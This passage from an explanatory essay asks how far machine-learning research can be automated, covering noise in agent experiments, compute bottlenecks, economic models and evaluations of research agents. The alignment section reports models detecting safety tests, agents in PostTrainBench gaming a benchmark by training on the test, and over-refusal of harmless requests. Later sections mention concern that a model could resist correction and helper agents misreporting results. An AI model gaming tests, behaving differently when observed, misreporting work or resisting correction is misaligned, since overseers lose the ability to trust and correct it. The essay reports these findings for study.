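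Suppose an agent tries 100 changes and none has any effect. The scores then spread around the baseline in a bell curve with some standard deviation σ. The chance that one score stays below x standard deviations is Φ(x), the area of the bell curve to the left of x. The chance that all 100 do is

Φ(x)^100

which reaches 50% at x ≈ 2.46. On average, the best of the 100 useless changes looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline. A single comparison that came out this well would convince most researchers. The best of ten useless changes looks about 1.5 standard deviations better, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

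The size of this apparent gain depends on σ. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.004 across repeated runs, the best useless change will seem to lower it by 0.010. On a 30-question test with a standard deviation of 9 points, the best useless change will seem to add about 23 points. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions, it would seem to add only about one point.

Real research mixes useful changes with useless ones. If the true effects of the changes have a standard deviation τ around zero, the expected true gain from a change is its measured gain multiplied by

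τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is half as large as σ, this fraction is 0.2. A change that looks 2.5 standard deviations better is then, on average, only 0.5 standard deviations better. The change is still worth having, but an agent that reports the measured gain overstates the real one fivefold.

The keep-or-discard loop in autoresearch can also mislead. After one lucky run, the best score overstates how well the code performs, and the agent may discard a real improvement that doesn't beat it. Noise could be one reason some of Karpathy's gains didn't recur in the next session, although the changes may also have depended on each other.

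Results on MLE-bench give some evidence of the effect. Agents there use a practice score to choose one of their solutions, which the benchmark then grades on hidden data. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which choosing the solution with the best hidden score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That probably overstates the harm, because luck also affects which solution gets the best hidden score.

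The simplest remedy is to rerun the best candidates. If the agent runs its top five four more times each, with new random seeds, the 100 trials become 120. Averaging four runs halves the noise, and a useless change that first looked 2.5 standard deviations better will, on average, show no improvement in the new runs. The extra 20% of compute is easy to spare when runs take five minutes, but a company can't so easily repeat a training run that takes three months.

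He and colleagues recommend a stricter separation between the score that guides the agent's search and a protected test used at the end to determine whether the result counts. The agent receives only a general verdict from the protected test, since it could start to optimize the test score if it saw it. The agent can therefore learn very little from its most trustworthy evidence. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each verdict reveals a little information about it.

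Without the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, readers of published research may also be unable to tell whether a reported result was the only attempt or the best of a hundred. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but seeds or execution records for only 38%.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as people intend. Alignment researchers write code, train small models and read results on a screen, just like researchers who test learning-rate schedules. If working on a computer were enough to make a field easy to automate, alignment research would be as easy to automate as the rest of machine learning.

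Lermen expects alignment research to lag behind research that makes models more capable. Capability researchers can measure progress on code or mathematics, while alignment researchers want properties such as honesty or a willingness to accept correction, which are hard to define, let alone score. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Suppressing those internal signals made the model behave somewhat worse. A good score may therefore describe how a model behaves when it detects a test. An agent that optimized such a score could make a model better at passing tests without making it safer.

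Models can also score well on safety tests for the wrong reasons. In RSI Arena, the model with the lowest risk on one safety benchmark also refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's assistant. The untrained base model did well on two of the safety tests because it seldom gave a coherent answer. A researcher needs at least two scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for helping with harmless ones, and has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

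The forum essay *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only alignment's final goal, safely building an AI far more capable than humans, is unusually hard to verify. Other researchers can judge whether an alignment paper is technically correct or a tool is useful about as well as they can in any other field. Medical researchers cannot train an agent on whether its ideas cure Alzheimer's disease either, because the answer takes too long to arrive. The essay describes the important question in capability research as "which line went up".

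PostTrainBench supports the last point. Lermen lists as an advantage of capability research that a model can't fake high performance, but agents faked it there by training on the test. Over a week or a month, researchers in both fields rely on proxies. A company that picks a bad proxy for capability will probably find out later, when it trains the large model or when customers complain. If its proxy for honesty is bad, the company may see no sign of the problem, because the model has learned to behave well under observation, and Lermen worries that a sufficiently capable model could by then resist correction.

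Parts of alignment research have good metrics, and agents have done well on them, as in Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. In August 2026 the company reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures, which is better evidence than success on a single problem.

The choice of targets could still explain much of the result. Showing that a failure has become rarer requires recognizing and counting it before and after the fix. This excludes the failures that worry Lermen most, such as deception that a model hides during tests. The ten successes therefore provide little evidence about those failures, however well the agents did the work.

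A follow-up study could measure how much the choice of targets matters. Outside researchers would list the alignment problems they consider most important, regardless of how easy they are to score, and Anthropic would draw ten at random. Experts who had not seen the agents' own scores would then judge the results. If agents did about as well on these ten, the original choice of targets explained little. The experts might need months, though, and might disagree on some problems.

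## Large training runs and the supply of compute

A five-minute training run costs so little that an agent can do hundreds that lead nowhere. The run that produces a leading company's next model takes months, uses tens of thousands of processors and may happen only once, and faster coding doesn't shorten it. If progress depends on runs like this, machine learning has slow, expensive experiments too, and its advantage over biology is smaller than the overnight loops of short runs suggest.

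### How long a large run takes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. Multiplying the middle values (geometric means) gives

63,000 processors × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The low ends of all three ranges give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, though the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high. Newer models may have taken longer to train or cost more, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

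Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Companies have economic reasons to avoid runs longer than about nine months, and on this trend they would reach that length around 2027, give or take two years.

A simple model shows why a run can be too long. Suppose a company fixes its hardware and methods when a run starts, and that what it could start with improves at rate g. If it starts D years before a deadline, the useful work it gets done is proportional to

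D × e^(−gD)

which is largest at D = 1/g. A best length of nine months, or 0.75 years, corresponds to g = 1.33, meaning that the company's starting position improves e^1.33, or 3.8, times a year. If agents doubled g, the best length would fall to four and a half months. Faster research would therefore shorten the largest runs, because a long run would be out of date before it ended.

### Most research compute goes elsewhere

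OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending when they went public.

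| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. The shares also measure spending, and experiments waste more money than final runs do because processors sit idle between runs and after crashes. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain.

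Newer figures show the totals growing but seldom break them down. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for developing the model as a whole. It estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, out of expenses of roughly $9.7 billion. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute, including compute for serving users. Epoch AI puts that total at roughly three times OpenAI's 2025 budget.

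These numbers weaken the simplest form of the objection. Researchers don't spend most of their compute on full-scale runs, so they must learn most of what they know from smaller experiments. But this smaller-scale work can still be very expensive. OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final runs, so compute may limit the research long before the final run starts.

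In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models for security reasons. In the following week, the processors allocated to those models fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss, as OpenAI reported in September. Researchers apparently had other experiments waiting for processors. The allocation figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

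### Predicting a large run from small ones

To avoid testing every idea at full size, researchers train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. A common curve is

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b)

where L(C) is the loss after training with compute C, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b describe the size of the remaining loss and how fast it shrinks.

Suppose a team trains its standard recipe with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and gets losses of 3.400, 3.071 and 2.810. The loss falls by 0.329 and then by 0.261. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the size of the fall by 10^(−b), so 10^(−b) = 0.261/0.329 = 0.79 and b is about 0.1. The size of the first fall then gives a = 0.329/(1 − 0.79), or about 1.6, and L₀ = 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8. With 100,000 units, the team should expect

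L = 1.8 + 1.6 × 100,000^(−0.1) ≈ 2.31

The three small runs use 111 units between them, or about 0.1% of the compute in the large one.

The team can fit another curve to a new recipe and compare the two. In this invented example, the new recipe loses every small test and wins the large one:

| Compute | Standard recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.400 | 3.500 |
| 10 | 3.071 | 3.120 |
| 100 | 2.810 | 2.824 |
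| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 2.306 | 2.279 |

The new recipe's loss follows 1.8 + 1.7 × C^(−0.11), which crosses the standard curve at about 430 units. An agent that compared the recipes only at one small size would discard the new one, even though the slopes of the curves show that it does better at larger sizes.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. If the loss from the standard recipe's 100-unit run had been 0.004 higher by chance, the same method would predict a loss about 0.026 higher at 100,000 units, which is as large as the new recipe's whole advantage. Researchers can reduce this error by fitting the curve to many more than three runs, including some fairly large ones, but those runs take time and compute.

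If an effect appears only in training runs above a certain size, smaller runs cannot reveal it, however many there are. This may have been true of training on human feedback. The researchers in the Forethought interviews were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much algorithmic progress has saved proportionally more compute for large models than for small ones. Economists and forecasters, by contrast, usually assume that a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimated that better algorithms for pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, raised efficiency by about 1.5 times a year at small scale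 and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models.

Over five years, those rates compound to about 7.6 times for small models and 98 times for large ones. The new recipe in the invented example also improves relative to the standard one as compute grows. It needs 114 units of compute to match the loss that the standard recipe reaches with 100. It needs only about 61,000 units to match the standard recipe at 100,000, and about half as much compute as the standard recipe at a million.

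Some of the measured gains from better algorithms appeared only in larger training runs. Agents that tuned small models and scaled up the winners would therefore miss many of the improvements that help most at large scale, unless they also ran enough medium-sized experiments to see how the gains change with scale. For the same reason, past progress is a doubtful guide to research with a fixed amount of compute.

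Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In such a world, even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for more chips.

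Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that would work well at larger scale and little incentive to look for others. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might have found different improvements. We can't tell from the historical record, because no leading company has spent years doing research on a fixed supply.

### More researchers with the same compute

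The dispute is therefore partly about how long large training runs take, and partly about whether a company with the same processors and far more research labor would make much faster progress.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that compute would become the limit on automated research. Chan and colleagues cite their work and say compute bottlenecks might slow automated research, though they still find some speed-up plausible. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, attribute to skeptics the argument that however many ideas researchers have, they eventually have to test them in experiments that use a lot of compute. A company that already has more good ideas than it can test would gain little from another thousand.

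Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, like Aschenbrenner, reply that smarter researchers get more from each experiment. Such researchers can avoid bugs and uninformative tests, and can use small runs to decide which large ones are worthwhile. The researchers Forethought interviewed also expected gains from allocating resources better and analyzing results faster.

Some of these gains have a ceiling. Suppose a team has enough compute for 100 medium-sized experiments, but bugs ruin 30 and another 40 produce no new information. An agent that prevented all this waste would raise the number of useful experiments from 30 to 100, a factor of 3.3. After that, it could learn more only by getting more information from each experiment or by making the experiments smaller. Smaller experiments could bring much larger gains, but only if their results extrapolate correctly to larger scales.

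Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, C is compute, L now stands for labor instead of loss, and α is the weight on compute. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, not a standard deviation. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = C^α × L^(1−α).

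Take α = 0.5, with compute and labor both starting at 1, so that output starts at 1 too. Then multiply labor by ten and leave compute alone. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−1)]^(−1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × √10]² ≈ 4.3

The gap widens as labor grows:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
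| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, a million automated researchers would at most double research output, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives when only half the work becomes faster. At σ = 2, a hundred times the labor yields about thirty times the output, even with a fixed supply of processors. Progress could rise by less than research output if good ideas become harder to find.

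### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other. A σ of 2 means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee.

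They estimated σ twice from the same 27 company-years. With research compute itself as the input, σ came out at 2.58, so labor could replace compute fairly easily. They then made the input the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

Here x measures how much researchers gain from extrapolating. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

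The estimates disagree because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like substitution toward the cheaper input. But the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

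Both estimates are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of the compute each company used for training. This introduces little error if the true ratio was constant, even if it was not a third. The assumption matters more for the estimate near zero. If research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, holding one constant also holds the other constant, so the estimate reflects only how headcount changed with relative wages. Whitfill and Wu warn that this result could be badly wrong, because they in effect assume that the number of large experiments never changed.

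The favorable estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements, although the margin of error includes 1.

Eth and Davidson's reply can be stated precisely in terms of x. Whitfill and Wu keep x fixed, as it would be if AI systems were no better than people at learning from small experiments. If agents raised x from 1,000 to 10,000, the same processors would support ten times as many informative experiments, even with σ near zero. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that raising x is hard, because small experiments are worst at revealing improvements that depend on scale. Much of the dispute about labor and compute therefore depends on how well people or AI systems can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones.

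Some economic models leave out limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) covers only the conditions for AI labor to replace human labor, and leaves limits on training and experiment compute to later work. A favorable result from such a model shows that labor wouldn't be the obstacle, but compute could still be one.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

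The formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but agents also use compute. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. That money would rent 50 H100 processors for a day at $2 an hour each. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than that, but processors that are running agents can't run experiments at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

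OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the number of respondents as 101.

Suppose both medians describe the same team. Losing its agents would then reduce its output as much as losing 30% of its compute or 40% of its people. With σ = 1, this implies a weight on compute of α = 0.59, because 0.7^0.59 and 0.6^0.41 both equal about 0.81. Without agents, the team would produce about 81% as much as it does now, so the agents raise its output by about 23%. The same calculation gives 26% with σ = 0.5 and 22% with σ = 2.

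The answers therefore imply a useful but modest gain and provide almost no evidence about whether labor can replace compute. They are also opinions about a hypothetical trade. A team might feel the loss of processors at once, while some effects of losing colleagues might not appear within three months.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This comes closer to the disputed point, but few managers could detect the difference that σ makes when labor only doubles. With α = 0.5, doubling labor multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. A tenfold increase in labor would separate the cases clearly, but nobody has managed a team through one with compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a better test, in which teams are randomly assigned different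 amounts of labor and compute. They note that AI labor could make such an experiment cheaper.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether better models already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute. Their condition is

R × E × A > 1

where R is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, E is how much research effort increases when models become more capable, and A is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. Each is an elasticity, a percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in another.

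They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They set R to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They set A to 6.5 because models gain about 6.5 index points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. This assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. E must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to make research about 15% more productive.

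Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If OpenAI's staff are right that agents are worth 40% of headcount, agents multiply labor by only 1/0.6, or 1.67, which would be about 3% per point over the same 16 points.

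But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The authors believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The value of R supports that forecast less than it appears to, because it comes from a period when staff and compute both grew about threefold a year. It therefore describes what happens when they grow together. If σ is low and only labor grows, each additional unit of labor will add less to research effort than the one before, and E will fall as agents become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues list compute bottlenecks first among their reasons for doubting that progress will accelerate by itself.

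### A training run and a clinical trial

A company can shorten a training run by adding processors. With perfect efficiency, doubling them would cut a 122-day run to 61 days. The actual saving would be smaller, because processors that share a task spend time exchanging results, and each adjustment to the model has to finish before the next one starts. In a drug trial, by contrast, adding hospitals speeds up the recruitment of patients but doesn't shorten the follow-up.

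Training runs have become longer partly because companies used their additional processors to train larger models instead of finishing sooner. A company that needed a quick answer could train a model of last year's size on this year's hardware. But a drug company that needs to know how many patients survive three years must wait three years, unless it accepts a measure that takes less time.

A company that needs more processors can rent them, even from a competitor. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, now rents out some of its data-center capacity, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and Google among the customers. Building new capacity is slower and depends on people outside the industry. Developers canceled at least 20 data-center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

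Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues use. Epoch AI thinks most of this compute probably doesn't go to leading models, so the companies that build them could still take a larger share. It also warns that continued scaling would require faster construction overall, when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

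METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, polled eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Both groups thought the supply of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and they considered better post-training the most likely source of rapid improvement.

Spending more can therefore shorten one company's wait more easily than the whole industry's. Until manufacturers make more chips, a company that rents another 60,000 processors to finish its training run early leaves fewer for everyone else's experiments.

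## Choosing what to study and judging open-ended results

When processors are scarce, somebody has to decide which experiments to run, and no program can score that decision at the time. Whether the researcher with the learning-rate schedule spent her time well depends partly on what she would have discovered by working on something else, which she will never know. It also depends on how the schedule works in models that don't exist yet, and she may have to wait a year to find out. The wait can be much longer. Most machine learning researchers of the 1990s and 2000s thought neural networks were a poor bet, and results changed their minds only around 2012.

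Experts can't settle in advance what is worth studying, because they disagree even about finished work. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

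The two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each has accepted 12 or 13 that the other rejected, about half its list. Committees that chose their 25 papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of all papers on average (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). So the reviewers shared some idea of quality, but they disagreed only a third less than they would have by chance.

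Proposals are presumably harder to judge than finished papers, since nobody has seen the results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then kept only the judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence. Even on the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate human agreement at 77%, compared with 50% by chance.

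### Other sciences have the same problem

Choosing what to study and judging open-ended results are hard in other sciences too. A biologist who picks the wrong protein to study may need ten years to find out, and she won't learn what the other protein would have shown. The proof checker Lean can verify a mathematician's proof but can't rank theorems by importance. If anything, machine learning researchers find out whether an idea was good sooner than most scientists, because a company that adopts a bad one may see the problem in its next model. Their lessons probably also go out of date sooner, since an idea that fails on this year's models may work on larger ones.

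There is little direct evidence on whether agents find judgement harder in one field than another. Kirgis and colleagues point to one similar test in the natural sciences, by Ahmed and colleagues, in which experts compared agents' papers with published studies. In that test, the answers were already public and the judges had not written the original studies, so its results can't be compared directly with those from machine learning.

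If judgement is hard to automate in all sciences, machine learning research can still be the easiest to automate, but its lead shrinks. In a hypothetical machine learning project, judgement takes 20% of the time and waiting for runs takes 10%. In a hypothetical biology project, judgement also takes 20%, but waiting takes 40%. If agents did everything except the waiting instantly, the machine learning project would go 10 times as fast and the biology project 2.5 times as fast. If people still had to supply the judgement at their usual pace, the speedups would be 3.3 and 1.7 times, so machine learning's lead would fall from a factor of four to a factor of two.

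### Agents before the reviewers

The first well-known attempts to test agents on whole research projects relied on ordinary peer review. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One paper scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Later that year the company Intology reported that a leading language processing conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had helped with the manuscript and the reply to reviewers.

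These were milestones, but they are hard to interpret when reviewing is as noisy as it is at NeurIPS. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of getting past reviewers, the chance that at least one of three does is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Sakana disclosed all three attempts, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that other developers don't have to, and that generating more papers costs very little.

Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation". An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The people who wrote the paper, who have spent months on that question, then grade the agent's answer.

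They ran two, both on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behavior) breaks down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The second, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. The task is to design an alarm that goes off when new data have drifted far enough to make the predictions worse, but not when the drift is harmless.

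The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. It had $3,000 of credit for the model, separate credit for processors, and access to the web, and it worked for up to six days, including a one-day extension. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors then graded the papers using the conference's form.

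| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. They solved every technical problem themselves except one bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also found the agents' first hypotheses close to their own early ideas. The agents didn't fake anything. They began with claims that would have made more attractive papers and dropped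 them when the experiments failed. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

### Where the judgement failed

The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and try three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Much later, it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the agent's main claim no longer held.

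The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then argued that no alarm of the kind requested could exist, and spent most of the remaining 110 or so hours defending that conclusion. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work. So the agent may have been right to reject those signals but wrong to conclude that nothing else would work.

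Kirgis and colleagues trace much of the trouble to small tests on handpicked or artificial data. A short calculation shows why such tests call for patience. Say an idea has a 30% chance of being good, and a small test detects a good idea only 30% of the time and wrongly passes a bad one 5% of the time. If the idea fails the test, the chance that it is good is still

0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24

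If an idea failed a test that detects good ideas 90% of the time, the chance that it was good would fall to 0.04. Failing the weak test would hardly change a sensible researcher's mind. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped each one after a weak test, so they ended up with the least interesting ones.

The two agents also had plenty of warning. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections that human reviewers later raised. But it listed these among dozens of minor objections, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting over. One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

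Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the earlier failure. The new agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had drifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had almost nothing left to test its best candidate properly. Like the earlier agent, it produced no new contribution.

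Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge, along with the full logs for the project whose original paper is now public. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim. No person worked under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and far more processor time, so a good researcher with six days might also have written a weak paper.

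Both models are also out of date. Newer models are much better on at least one part of research judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with them.

### Measuring the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, test how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once somebody else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and keep the details secret so that the answers can't leak. Each attempt goes like this:

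1. The model under test reads the task and describes an experiment in words. It may not write or run the code.
2. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 processor and reports back.
3. The model studies the report and proposes the next experiment.
4. The attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total.

Because the same agent does all the coding, differences between models should reflect their choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant areas, at least two per task. The researchers worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task is the standard.

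They report two measures. The compute multiplier compares how much processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

The performance multiplier ignores time and compares final scores, counted from a deliberately naive solution:

performance multiplier = (model − naive) / (expert − naive)

If an expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, the model has a compute multiplier of 2 and a performance multiplier of 1.5.

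Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 20 models, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of acceleration.

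Both rates can be right, because progress within an attempt usually slows down. If the final score grows with the fifth root of processor time, doubling the score takes 32 times as much time. A score that doubles in 14.6 months then corresponds to a 32-fold increase in processor time, or one doubling every 2.9 months. This slowdown within attempts may also explain part of the acceleration. An expert's score climbs fast early in an attempt, so even a large improvement in a weak model's score adds little to the time an expert would need to match it. Near the end the expert's score hardly moves, so a small improvement adds many hours.

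Which rate matters depends on what a company lacks. A company short of processors gains directly from a higher compute multiplier. For a company that needs results its own researchers couldn't reach at all, the better guide is the performance multiplier, which is rising much more slowly.

The fast trend covers less than a year, or about three doublings, and with only eight tasks the confidence interval for the doubling time is wide, from 1.7 to 5.0 months. The tasks are also easier to score than most research. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the practice scores, so the models had to infer what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with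 the scores visible.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers, has a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal. Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts when it had a defined problem and a score, but failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient when the problem and score are defined, but TasteVal can't show how much better it is at deciding what would count as an answer.

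### A forecast revised

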